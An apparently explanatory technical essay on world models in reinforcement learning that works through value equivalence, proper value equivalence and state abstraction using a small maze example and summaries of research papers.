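# What behavioural tests can show about an agent's world model when the model need only be accurate for its tasks

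## What is a world model, and how would behaviour show that an agent has one?

A world model is an agent's information about how its actions change its environment. A robot with a world model can estimate, before it moves, where turning its wheels will take it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds and use them to predict the outcomes of candidate actions. Around 1990, Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture applied the idea to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. A Dyna agent learns a model from its experience and uses it to plan while it continues to act.

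People now apply the term "world model" to video generators, learned simulators and language models, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that one can view even a bare rule for choosing actions as implicitly containing a model of the world. Some researchers judge a world model by whether it captures the entities and relations needed to interpret the present situation, others by how well it predicts how that situation will develop. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that papers can therefore report strong progress under one reading of the term and not be comparable with papers that use another. Its core definition is the usual one in reinforcement learning, that a world model predicts the next state given a state and an action.

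### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning usually describes an environment as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and yields a numerical reward. The transition kernel, written $p(s'|s,a)$, gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

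A small maze makes this concrete. The agent starts at a junction, J, where it can go "left" or "right". "Left" leads to room A with probability 0.7 and to room B with probability 0.3. "Right" always leads to room C. Rooms A and B both lead to the exit, E, whereas C leads to another room, D, and only then to E. Everywhere except J the two actions do the same thing. The transition kernel fits in a short table:

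| Current state | Next state after "left" | Next state after "right" |
|---|---|---|
| J | A (probability 0.7) or B (probability 0.3) | C |
| A | E | E |
| B | E | E |
| C | D | D |
| D | E | E |

Each run through the maze, called an episode, ends at E, and the next starts at J, so an experimenter can have the agent face the junction as many times as they like.

The table contains no rewards. The reward function, $r(s,a)$, is specified separately, so an experimenter can change it without moving any walls or doors. One task might reward the agent for passing through B and another for reaching E quickly, but the dynamics (the environment's behaviour as the kernel describes it) are the same in both.

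A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in each state. We compare policies by adding up their rewards over time, usually counting later rewards for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, $\gamma = 0.99$ makes a reward of 1 worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

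The value function of a policy gives the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it as an infinite sum. Written out term by term, it is

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots \;\big|\; s_0 = s \,\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $s_0$ is the state the agent starts from, $r_0$, $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that could happen while the agent follows $\pi$. A Q-value is the same sort of quantity for a single action: the expected discounted reward from taking a given action in a given state and following a given policy afterwards.

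The sum in that formula runs over an endless future, which makes it awkward to compute directly. The Bellman operator replaces it with a one-step update. It takes any guess $v$ about the values of states and returns a new guess:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a|s) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a) \,\big(\, r(s,a) + \gamma \, v(s') \,\big)$$

Here $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$.

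The update adds the immediate reward to the discounted guess about the next state's value, then averages this sum over actions drawn from the policy and next states drawn from the kernel. Repeating the update brings any initial guess ever closer to the true value function $v_\pi$.

The operator contains the transition kernel, so an agent must know the kernel to apply the operator exactly. Model-based agents learn approximations of the kernel and the reward function and use them to plan, which means computing what to do from a model. Model-free agents estimate values from sampled experience, or improve a policy directly, without building an explicit model. They can still act well, because an agent that has the Q-values of the best policy only has to pick the action with the highest Q-value and doesn't need to predict where that action leads. The label "model-free" describes how engineers set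 the agent up, so an agent with that label could still contain a model after training.

### Three claims under one name

Someone who says that an agent has a world model may be making any of these claims:

1. The agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the dynamics.
2. The agent represents the dynamics internally.
3. The agent uses that representation to plan.

The claim about reconstruction is that someone given the complete policy, but no other access to the environment, could recover the transition kernel, at least approximately. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this claim in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as any approximation of the transition kernel with bounded error, and they prove that the choices of an agent competent at a sufficiently varied set of goals determine one. They note that this result shows that the policy encodes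 a model, but does not show whether the agent plans with the model or what the agent knows.

This result differs from an older tradition because the model has to match the real dynamics. Savage's representation theorem lets us ascribe beliefs and preferences to any agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality. Richens and colleagues point out that we may be able to fit beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts purely at random, and that such beliefs need not have any connection with the environment.

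Reconstruction can also be partial. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates how much an observer learns about an unknown environment from being told the optimal policy for one task. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, the observer learns $n \log m$ bits, or $\log m$ bits per state. The derivation assumes that exactly one policy is optimal in almost every environment. The maze is an exception, because the two actions are equally good in most of its rooms. Transition probabilities are real numbers, which take infinitely many bits to specify exactly, so one optimal policy gives some information about the kernel but leaves much of it undetermined.

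Being able to reconstruct the transition kernel from an agent's behaviour does not show that the agent represents it internally. An agent could consist of nothing but an enormous table listing the best action for every combination of goal and state. If the goals are varied enough, an outsider could reconstruct the kernel from the table, even though no entry is a transition probability and the agent never predicts anything. The agent doesn't need a model to look up actions, though whoever filled in the table may well have needed one.

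How much this example proves depends on what counts as a representation, and fields differ on that. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare the concept across philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science. In the most permissive usage, common in machine learning, an internal state represents anything it carries information about. Stricter usages also require that the information be relevant to the system's goals and in a format that other parts of the system could easily process, or that it actually affect what the system does. Their standard example of the gap is the retina, whose output carries information about which object is in view but needs much more processing by the brain before the object's identity is easy to read off. The enormous table likewise contains information about the dynamics, but in a form that would be little use to a planner.

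An agent can also represent the environment's state without representing its dynamics. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose criteria for saying that a network learns and uses a world model, and illustrate them with a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. Roughly, the network qualifies if it computes motor commands from camera images through an intermediate stage that encodes the robot's position on a floor plan. Further conditions exclude cases in which such a stage is a trivial consequence of the data or the task. The criteria cover only the state of the world, and the paper leaves the effects of actions to future work. An agent in the maze could have activations that distinguish all six locations but nothing that encodes where "left" leads from J.

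Planning requires still more, because an agent can hold a representation and fail to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in four open-weight language models. The experimenters assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a grid (or the points of a line), gave the models long sequences of words from walks over the layout, and measured the models' hidden states. These came to mirror the layout, with similar activations for words on neighbouring squares. The experimenters then asked for a valid next word in two ways. When the model could continue the sequence directly, it reliably named a neighbouring square. When the sequence was in the user's message and the model had to answer in a separate reply, it struggled, although its activations mirrored the layout at least as well as in the first case.

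A second task asked the models to infer a rule such as "two squares down" from examples and apply it to a new word. Their accuracy on the four-by-four grid was about 40%. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, so difficulty with the rule cannot fully explain the low accuracy. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" in a given context if it can be decoded from the activations but does not affect the response.

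There is good evidence that an agent can plan even when its designers have given it no explicit model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a model-free agent trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make a level unsolvable. It found that the agent forms internal plans that predict the long-term effects of actions on the environment. When the experimenters altered those plans inside the network, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly.

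### What a behavioural test can reach

A behavioural test uses only what an agent does or outputs, not its internal activations. This includes the agent's moves in a maze, its choice between two goals, and the text a language model prints. The Sokoban study is not a behavioural test, because the experimenters read the agent's activations and then rewrote them, as well as watching it play.

Behavioural tests bear directly on the claim about reconstruction, because a policy specifies behaviour. But a test only samples the policy, which covers every state, and every goal too if the agent takes instructions. The experimenter observes some of these and has to make assumptions about the rest or ignore it. Behavioural tests also work when the developer keeps the network's weights private, a large practical advantage that Richens and colleagues mention.

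Behaviour is indirect evidence of internal representation and planning, so inferring either from it requires a further premise. The most natural one is economy. A table with a row for every goal would be impossibly large, so an agent of limited size that handles many goals it never met in training probably computes its actions from something more compact. This argument is reasonable, and stronger when the goals are more varied, but it does not establish what the compact thing is or whether the agent uses it to look ahead. Around the time the Sokoban agent's plans emerged in training, it also began to play better when it had extra computation before acting. An experimenter could detect that improvement from behaviour alone and would have some reason to suspect planning, but finding the plans and showing that they affected its actions required access to the network.

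Behaviour is even weaker evidence that an agent lacks a world model. An experimenter who had seen only the separate replies in the study by Lepori and colleagues might have wrongly concluded that the models had no representation of the grid. Richens and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on recovering a model from behaviour, since an agent might learn the dynamics well but plan badly, and its choices would then understate what it had learned.

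There is also some disagreement about whether the definition of "represents" should mention a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's (2023) proposal that a system represents a feature only relative to a task, and only if it uses the information for that task. The objection is that this makes verdicts much less general and so less explanatory. This objection has some force when the question is how to define representation. Behavioural tests leave less choice about whether to mention a task, because their evidence always comes from particular tasks, and any verdict that goes beyond those tasks needs its own support.

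That matters because an agent can perform well without an accurate model of its whole environment. Baker and colleagues describe a rat searching a maze for food. The texture of the walls makes no difference to this task, so a rat with no information, or false information, about texture could find the food as fast as any other. If the rat has to climb out of the maze instead, its success may depend on texture. Zhu makes the same point about models in general, using the example of a model of the atmosphere. It captures what matters for forecasting the weather, and nobody expects it to reproduce the rest. Grimm and colleagues turn this idea into a design principle called value equivalence. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same Bellman updates for the policies and candidate value functions of interest.

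An agent can therefore do well with a model that is wrong about much of its world. A rat that finds the food has not shown how well it knows the walls. If it fails to climb out, it may lack the information about texture, or it may have that information but be unable to use it.

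## How much of its environment must a model get right for planning?

An agent whose only task is to leave the maze quickly needs to know very little of the transition kernel. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 on entering E and nothing otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.9. Rooms A, B and D lead straight to E, so each is worth 1. C is one step further away, so it is worth 0.9. E is worth 0 because the episode ends there.

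At the junction, "right" leads to C and is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. "Left" leads to A or B. If the agent's model gives A the probability $q$ and B the rest, "left" is worth

$$0.9 \times \big(q \times 1 + (1-q) \times 1\big) = 0.9$$

and $q$ drops out. The true value of $q$ is 0.7, but a model with 0.5, 0 or 1 leads to the same two numbers and the same choice. The error costs the agent nothing, and an experimenter who watches it go left every time learns nothing about $q$.

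### Training a model on values

The standard way to learn a model, maximum likelihood estimation, would still fit $q$. It picks, from the models the agent can represent, the one that gives the observed transitions the highest probability. If the agent has gone left a thousand times and landed in A about 700 times, maximum likelihood pushes $q$ towards 0.7, whether or not anything depends on it. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called this "an overkill" because it takes no account of the decision the model is for. They proposed training the model on its errors about values, an approach called value-aware model learning, which was the forerunner of value equivalence.

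For a given state, action and function $v$, the value-aware error is

$$\Big|\sum_{s'} \big(p(s'|s,a) - \tilde p(s'|s,a)\big)\, v(s')\Big|$$

where $\tilde p$ is the model's kernel. This is the gap between the average value of the next state in reality and its average value according to the model. Nobody knows the right value function before planning, so the 2017 method takes the worst case over all the value functions that the planner might use.

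A model with a high likelihood also does well by this measure. Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, points out that the error can't exceed $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ times the largest absolute value of $v$. Maximum likelihood minimises KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the true and modelled distributions. But the bound can be loose, and a model with a low likelihood can also do well. At the junction, a model of "left" with $q = 0.5$ has a divergence of 0.082, so the bound allows an error of up to 0.41, but the actual error in the exit task is 0. A model with $q = 1$ also has zero error in that task, even though its divergence is infinite because it rules out something that happens 30% of the time. Farahmand gives a more extreme case, in which the planner's value functions are all constant and every model therefore has zero error.

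*Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also describes the contrast in terms of pairs of states. Maximum likelihood penalises a model for predicting one state when another occurs, even if the two have the same value, whereas a value-aware loss does not penalise this error.

The worst case over a large set of functions is hard to compute, so Farahmand's 2018 version fits the model only to the value estimates the planner produces. The planner uses value iteration, which starts from a guess about the value of each state and repeatedly updates it, assuming the best action is taken each time. In each round the model only has to predict the expected value of the current guess after each action, and the algorithm refits the model before the next round. In the maze, suppose the first guess is the immediate rewards, which are 1 at A, B and D and 0 elsewhere.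 For the next update, the model only has to give the right probability that each action leads to A, B or D, and it can be wrong about which of the three.

### Value equivalence

Grimm and colleagues turned this idea into a relation between models. They count the reward function as part of a model, so a model is a pair $m = (r, p)$. Choose a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that give each state a number. Write $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ for the Bellman operator that uses the rewards and kernel of $m$, and $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ for the one that uses those of a second model, $\tilde m$. The two models are value equivalent for the chosen sets if

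$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{whenever } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

To check this, take one policy and one function, apply a single Bellman update with each model, and compare the results state by state. They have to match for every pairing of a policy with a function. The functions don't have to be the true values of anything, since a planner also applies the operator to its early, wrong guesses. If both models contain the true rewards, the reward terms cancel and the condition becomes

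$$\sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s'} \big(p(s'|s,a) - \tilde p(s'|s,a)\big)\, v(s') = 0 \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Each pairing gives one linear equation per state that the model's probabilities must satisfy. These equations restrict only certain averages of the model's predictions.

In the exit task every policy's value function gives A and B the same value, so no equation built from those functions involves $q$. Now add a function that is 1 at B and 0 everywhere else. Updating it at J under the policy "always left" gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 with the true kernel and 0.9 × (1 − $q$) with the model. These agree only if $q = 0.7$. One extra function therefore separates all the models that the exit task could not, but it isn't the value function of any policy in that task. (A task with a reward for passing through B would supply a function that treats A and B differently, which is how several rewards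 can remove the ambiguity.)

A planner working on the exit task does not need that function. A and B both yield a reward of 1 and lead to E, so one update gives them the same value whatever the initial guess, and later updates keep them equal. Grimm and colleagues prove a general version of this for any set of functions that is closed under Bellman updates, meaning that updating a function in the set always gives another function in the set. If a model is equivalent to the environment for all policies and all functions in such a set, a planner that starts from one of those functions reaches the same solution with the model as with the true kernel.

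Adding policies or functions can only remove models from the equivalent class. The true model always stays in the class, and it is the only member once the sets contain all policies and all functions. If the agent can't represent the true model, the class may be empty.

Adding a function to $\mathcal{V}$ rules out no further models if it is a weighted sum of functions already there. The exit task has infinitely many policies, but each one's value function is a weighted average of the value functions of "always left" and "always right", so the task supplies only two independent functions. Similarly, a set with one policy per action, each taking its action everywhere, can stand in for all policies.

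Grimm and colleagues also bound how much of the kernel remains free when the rewards are known. The bound on the dimension of the equivalent class, roughly the number of values one can still choose independently, is

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $m$ is the number of independent policies in $\Pi$, and $k$ is the number of linearly independent functions in $\mathcal{V}$, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The bound holds only if the policies are independent in every state. For example, two policies that differ only at J give no information about how the actions differ in C.

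The maze has 6 states and 2 actions, so its kernel has 12 rows. Each row has 6 probabilities that sum to 1, which makes 5 free numbers per row and 60 in total. With the two policies "always left" and "always right", $m = 2$ and the bound is 48 at $k = 2$. It falls by 12 with each further independent function and reaches 0 at $k = 6$, where only the true kernel is left. With a single policy the bound never falls below 36, because adding functions gives no information about the effects of actions that the policy doesn't take.

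For the exit task, $k = 2$, so the bound allows at most 48 of the 60 numbers to be free. The actual count in this maze is much lower, because the bound doesn't use the facts that each row sums to 1 and that probabilities can't be negative. For example, E is the only state worth 0, so a model gets the next state's value right from A, B or D only if it sends the agent to E. Going through the rows one by one leaves 9 free numbers: 2 for "left" at J, 3 for "right" at J, and 4 for the two actions in C. The 2 for "left" set how its probability is divided among A, B and D, which are all worth 1. A model in which "left" leads directly to D, a room that the agent can't reach in one step, is therefore as good for this task as an accurate one.

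### Proper value equivalence

The definition requires a choice of functions for $\mathcal{V}$, and including every function brings back the demand for a perfect model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) avoided this choice in *Proper Value Equivalence*. They first generalised the definition from one update to $k$ updates in a row. A model is order-$k$ value equivalent if $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v = \mathcal{T}_\pi^k v$ for every policy and function in the two sets. (This $k$ is unrelated to the $k$ in the dimension bound.) Such a model may be wrong about single steps if its errors cancel by the $k$-th.

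Their example is a ring of $n$ states in which every step moves the agent to the next state. In a false version of the ring, every state leads back to itself and gives a constant reward, chosen so that the discounted total over $n$ steps is the same as in the real ring. After $n$ steps, the agent is also back where it started in both rings. The two are therefore order-$n$ equivalent for every function, even though the false ring gets every transition wrong.

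As $k$ grows, the function one starts from matters less and less, because $k$ updates multiply its contribution by $\gamma^k$. With a discount factor of 0.9 that is about 0.04 after 30 updates and 0.002 after 60. In the limit only the policy's own value function remains, and the definition no longer needs a set of functions. A model is properly value equivalent for $\Pi$ if

$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi,$$

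that is, if every policy in the set has the same value function in the model as in the environment.

This class can contain more than one model even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. Grimm and colleagues show that a model belongs to it exactly when, for each policy, one update with the model leaves that policy's true value function unchanged. Each policy therefore tests the model only on its own value function. In the exit task, every policy's value function equals 1 at A, B and D, so no policy tests the model on a function that is 1 only at B.

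The false ring has a counterpart in the maze. Suppose the model has its own rewards as well as its own transitions, and no action in it ever moves the agent. Each step gives a reward of 0.1 in A, B or D, 0.09 in C and 0 in E. At J, "left" gives 0.09 and "right" gives 0.081. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward repeated forever is worth ten times a single reward, so A, B and D are worth 1 and C is worth 0.9, which are their true values. J is worth 0.9 to an agent that always chooses left and 0.81 to one that always chooses right, and policies that mix the two actions get the corresponding average. This model gives the right value for every policy in every state, although it is wrong about every transition that involves movement.

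| Model | Value of J under "always left" | Value of J under "always right" | Update at J, under "always left", of the function that is 1 only at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True kernel | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| "Left" leads to A or B with equal probability | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| "Left" always leads to A | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| "Left" always leads to D | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| No action moves the agent | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

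The one-step definition is stricter because it tests every policy on every function in the set. The frozen maze would fail it even without the function for B. Updating the value function of "always left" at J under "always right" gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with the true kernel. The frozen maze gives 0.081 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.891, because the agent is still at J in that model.

An agent can safely plan with any of these models that is equivalent to the environment for all policies. Suppose the model's best policy were not the best in the environment. Then some other policy would have a higher value in the environment, in at least one state. But the model gives every policy its true value, so that other policy would also have a higher value in the model, and the first policy would not be the model's best. For example, the frozen maze gives "always left" a higher value than "always right", so its best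 policy is also the best in the environment.

The proof needs only deterministic policies, which pick one action in each state, but it needs all of them. If one is left out and it is the only optimal policy, the model may undervalue it, and the planner may choose a worse one. An environment with 104 states and 4 actions has about 4 × 10⁶² deterministic policies, so no training procedure can check them one by one. According to Grimm and colleagues' analysis, MuZero's training loss promotes proper equivalence only for the agent's current policy.

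A model in this class can also give irrelevant variables any dynamics at all. Suppose a lamp hangs in the maze and changes colour at random, and neither the rewards nor the agent's movements depend on it. The state is now a pair $(x, y)$ of location and colour. Grimm and colleagues consider policies whose values depend only on $x$, and construct a model that predicts the location correctly but always predicts the same colour $y_0$:

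$$\tilde p(x', y' \,|\, x, y, a) = \begin{cases} p(x' \,|\, x, y, a) & \text{if } y' = y_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The value of the next state depends only on $x'$, so the false colour never affects an update. There is one such model for every colour, and all of them are properly value equivalent. One-step equivalence for all functions rules them out, because a function that is 1 whenever the lamp has a colour other than $y_0$ has a different expected value under the model than in the environment.

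The condition on the policies matters because some policies depend on the lamp. If a policy goes left when the lamp is green and right when it is red, its values depend on the colour. If the agent could pass the junction twice in an episode, a model would need the lamp's real dynamics to evaluate that policy. A model with false lamp dynamics would still plan just as well, since the best action at each location is the same whatever the colour. So for this kind of variable, equivalence for every policy is more than good planning requires.

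Grimm and colleagues also examined such models after training. They used a 104-state version of Four Rooms, a grid of rooms joined by doorways. The agent can move up, down, left or right, its moves go in the intended direction 80% of the time, and it earns a reward for reaching one corner. For each of several values of $k$, and for proper equivalence, they trained 120 models from random starting points. Models of higher order ended up further apart, as the theory predicts. The researchers then simulated 5,000 runs of 30 steps in one randomly chosen properly equivalent model, following the environment's optimal policy. The simulated agent often moved diagonally, which is impossible in the real grid.

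### Does a less faithful model plan better?

Some errors in a model do no harm to an agent's planning, and an agent of limited size may even do better if its model is wrong about things that don't matter for its task. Grimm and colleagues (2020) show this with an environment of three states. Every arrival in state 1 earns a reward of 1, and states 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1, so the best plan is to stay in state 1 as often as possible. Action $a$ keeps the agent there with probability 0.6 and otherwise leads to state 2. Action $b$ keeps it there with probability 0.4, so the agent should choose $a$.

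Now restrict the agent to models that give states 1 and 3 equal probability after either action in state 1. No such model is correct for $a$, whose true probabilities for the three states are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The two methods settle for different errors:

| | $a$: state 1 | $a$: state 2 | $a$: state 3 | $b$: state 1 | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | $a$ |
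| Maximum likelihood | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | $b$ |
| Value equivalence | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $a$ |

Maximum likelihood estimates the probability of state 2 exactly, but this doesn't help with planning, and the resulting model makes $a$ look worse than $b$. The value-equivalence method fits the one number that matters for planning as closely as it can. Its model predicts that $a$ never leads to state 2 and leads to state 3 half the time. In fact, $a$ leads to state 2 40% of the time and never to state 3, but the agent still plans correctly with this model.

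The paper's larger comparison used three environments: a 68-state Four Rooms, a 250-state game called Catch in which a paddle intercepts a falling ball, and the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Grimm and colleagues collected a million transitions with random actions and used each method to train models on them. They then planned with each model and scored the resulting policy in the real environment, over 30 runs. To limit the models' capacity in the first two environments, they restricted the rank of the transition matrices, which in effect routed every transition through a limited number of intermediate groups of states. For the cart, they similarly restricted the layers of a neural network.

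In one set of experiments on Four Rooms and Catch, $\mathcal{V}$ consisted of the value functions of randomly generated policies. The value-equivalent models led to better policies in every setting, and the gap was largest where capacity was most limited. I would not conclude much from the size of that gap.

The experimenters computed those value functions from the true environment, so the value-equivalence method had information that maximum likelihood lacked. Further experiments, on Catch and the cart, were fairer because $\mathcal{V}$ came from the kinds of function that the agent itself could represent, such as functions that give one value to a whole cluster of similar states. The value-equivalent models still performed much better than the maximum-likelihood models.

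In the 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues found a similar result for proper equivalence. They trained models of limited rank on the 104-state Four Rooms environment, some to match the values of deterministic policies only and others to match those of random policies too. Matching only deterministic policies is less demanding, and it led to better plans than matching both when the models had less capacity.

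These environments are small, and value-aware training has been harder to get working in large ones. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tried to explain why the approach had brought so little practical gain despite the theory behind it. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues later proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) that the usual losses, including MuZero's, can favour the wrong model when the model is stochastic.

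A typical loss is the squared difference between the values of two next states, one drawn from the model and one from the data. This penalises the model's own randomness along with its errors. For the function that is 1 only at B, if the model gives B the probability $b$ after "left", the expected loss is $0.7b + 0.3(1-b) = 0.3 + 0.4b$. This is lowest at $b = 0$, so training would lead the model to predict that "left" never leads to B, although it does 30% of the time. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting the variance of the model's predictions, estimated from two or more samples. The minimum then moves to the true probability, $b = 0.3$.

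They also prove that a deterministic model can be enough for one-step equivalence in a stochastic environment. One example is the exit-task model in which "left" always leads to A. In their experiments, though, stochastic models did better in some environments.

A focus on values does not always make the model's task easier. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* points out that a small error in the predicted state can produce a large error in value if the value function changes sharply nearby. A robot walking along a ledge can be wrong about the colour of the wall, but an error of a few centimetres in predicting where its next step will land could make it fall. The paper's method weights each prediction error by how steeply the estimated value changes at that point.

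## What can a task-relevant partial model leave out?

A model that only has to support good decisions can be wrong about irrelevant parts of the environment, or it can leave them out altogether. A partial model leaves them out. It covers only some state variables, actions, regions or quantities, and the maze offers an example of each:

- The lamp's colour affects neither the rewards nor the agent's movements, so the agent can drop that variable.
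- Rooms A and B both lead to the exit, so the agent can merge them into one state.
- An agent that always goes left can do without predictions about "right" and about rooms C and D.
- An agent in a hurry can predict how many steps remain (two after "left", three after "right") without predicting which rooms it will pass through.

*Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning* (Alver and Precup, 2023) traces partial models in reinforcement learning back to Talvitie and Singh (2008), who learned several models of one system, each covering part of what an observer sees. It also cites work by Khetarpal and colleagues on models that cover only some actions. A theorem discussed later is about such models.

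### Merging states

Dropping a variable is a special case of merging, because it merges all the states that differ only in that variable. But some merged states don't have well-defined dynamics. Suppose the agent merges A and C. The next state is then E if the agent arrived by going left and D if it arrived by going right, so the merged state has no transition probabilities that hold regardless of history. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives a similar example in which the expected reward also becomes ambiguous. Taking a weighted average over the merged states still gives a model, but it will only approximate the environment.

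*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) arranges the ways of merging states in a hierarchy of five levels. Each level requires merged states to have something in common, but less than the level above requires. One abstraction is finer than a second if the second merges every pair of states that the first merges. The table applies the hierarchy to the exit task, omitting E because the agent takes no action there.

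| What merged states must share | Groups in the exit task |
|---|---|
| Rewards, and probabilities of moving to each group | J; C; A, B and D |
| Q-values under every policy | J; C; A, B and D |
| Q-values under the best policy | J; C; A, B and D |
| A best action and its value | J and C; A, B and D |
| A best action | J, A, B, C and D |

J and C merge at the fourth level because both are worth 0.9 and "left" is a best action in both, though in C the other action is equally good. The levels based on Q-values group the rooms as the finest level does, unless the agent also earns 0.1 for leaving C. C is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, so its Q-values match those of A, B and D, and all four rooms merge at those levels. The finest level still separates C from the other three because C leads to D and they lead to E.

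*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, restates that planning with the merged states gives a policy that is optimal in the real environment at every level except the coarsest. The exit task shows how the coarsest level can fail. Once all five rooms are one state, "left" and "right" have the same rewards and consequences, so the planner calculates a tie and may go right at the junction. The agent needs only one state to follow the rule "always go left", but it can't work out that rule by planning with a one-state model. Q-learning, a model-free method that updates Q-values from experience, can also settle on a poor policy at this level.

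Coarser levels preserve less when the task changes. If the agent now earns a reward for passing through C, it can still work out from the finest level that it should go right, because that level separates C from J and from the other rooms. The fourth level has merged J with C, so it can't distinguish being at the junction from reaching C. With the 0.1 bonus, the levels based on Q-values fail too, since both actions at J lead to the same merged group.

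Even the finest level fails if the new task rewards passing through B, because that level merges B with A and D. Its groups stay exact only if the new reward is the same for all the states merged into a group. The probabilities of moving between groups do not depend on the reward, so they carry over. The levels based on values have no such guarantee, since two states may have the same value only because of the old rewards.

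An agent can guard against this by learning from several tasks and keeping any variable that at least one of them needs. Walsh and colleagues illustrate the method with a family of grid worlds in which each state has an X coordinate, a Y coordinate, a colour and a counter. An agent needs X, Y and the colour to preserve all the optimal Q-values, because one action changes the colour with a penalty that depends on the current colour. It needs only X and Y to preserve the best action and its value, and only X to preserve the best action alone. On new grids with different numbers of colours and counter values, planning with X and Y still gives an optimal policy, but planning with X alone does not.

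The method's guarantees require many source tasks, and Walsh and colleagues warn that the selected variables may not be enough for a rare new task. The guarantees in *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* similarly depend on a distribution of tasks.

### Keeping only the relevant variables

Alver and Precup ask which variables a model needs for a given task. They use "value-equivalent" more loosely than Grimm and colleagues do. They require any policy that is optimal in the model to be optimal in the environment too, but the model's values can otherwise be wrong. The relevant variables are those that are necessary and sufficient for such a model, and a minimal value-equivalent partial model covers exactly these.

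The main example is a squirrel that has to cross a grid to reach a nut while a hawk flies back and forth above it. The hawk moves five times as fast as the squirrel, which can shelter under bushes. A full description of the state also includes the position of a cloud, the wind direction in two rows and the weather. A minimal model needs only the squirrel's position and the hawk's position and direction. It needs the direction because the hawk's position alone does not determine where the hawk will be next.

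In their experiments, the squirrel lost nothing by planning with the minimal model, but it lost heavily when its model lacked relevant variables. When data were scarce, with 3 to 20 samples for each combination of state and action, the minimal model also gave somewhat better plans than models that included irrelevant variables. Planning with it was faster too, because the computation needed for each step of value iteration grows with the square of the number of states. Dropping a two-valued variable halves the number of states, which cuts that computation to a quarter.

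The experimenters chose the variables by hand for the squirrel. They then trained neural networks, which had to find the relevant variables themselves. In the task, the agent crosses a room to a goal while blue balls move in a different room. A regular agent learned its features (its internal description of the image) from both its value estimates and its model's predictions. It did well until the experimenters removed the balls, then failed completely, although the balls had never mattered to the task. An agent that learned its features from value estimates alone did better, and one that had also trained with balls of four colours did better still.

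The agents' behaviour did reveal something about their internal information in this case. If an agent's performance collapses when an irrelevant object disappears, the agent must have been relying on that object. But we can't tell from this whether the fault lies in its model, its features or its value estimates.

Alver and Precup tested only environments with a single task each. They expect that an agent facing a sequence of tasks would have to build up a set of minimal models. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study that situation in *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*. They define the minimal state for a task as the variables that directly affect the reward, plus those that directly affect these variables one step earlier. As stated, the definition goes back only one step, so if the reward depends on the agent's position, the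 position depends on whether a door is open, and the door depends on a key, it includes the door but omits the key.

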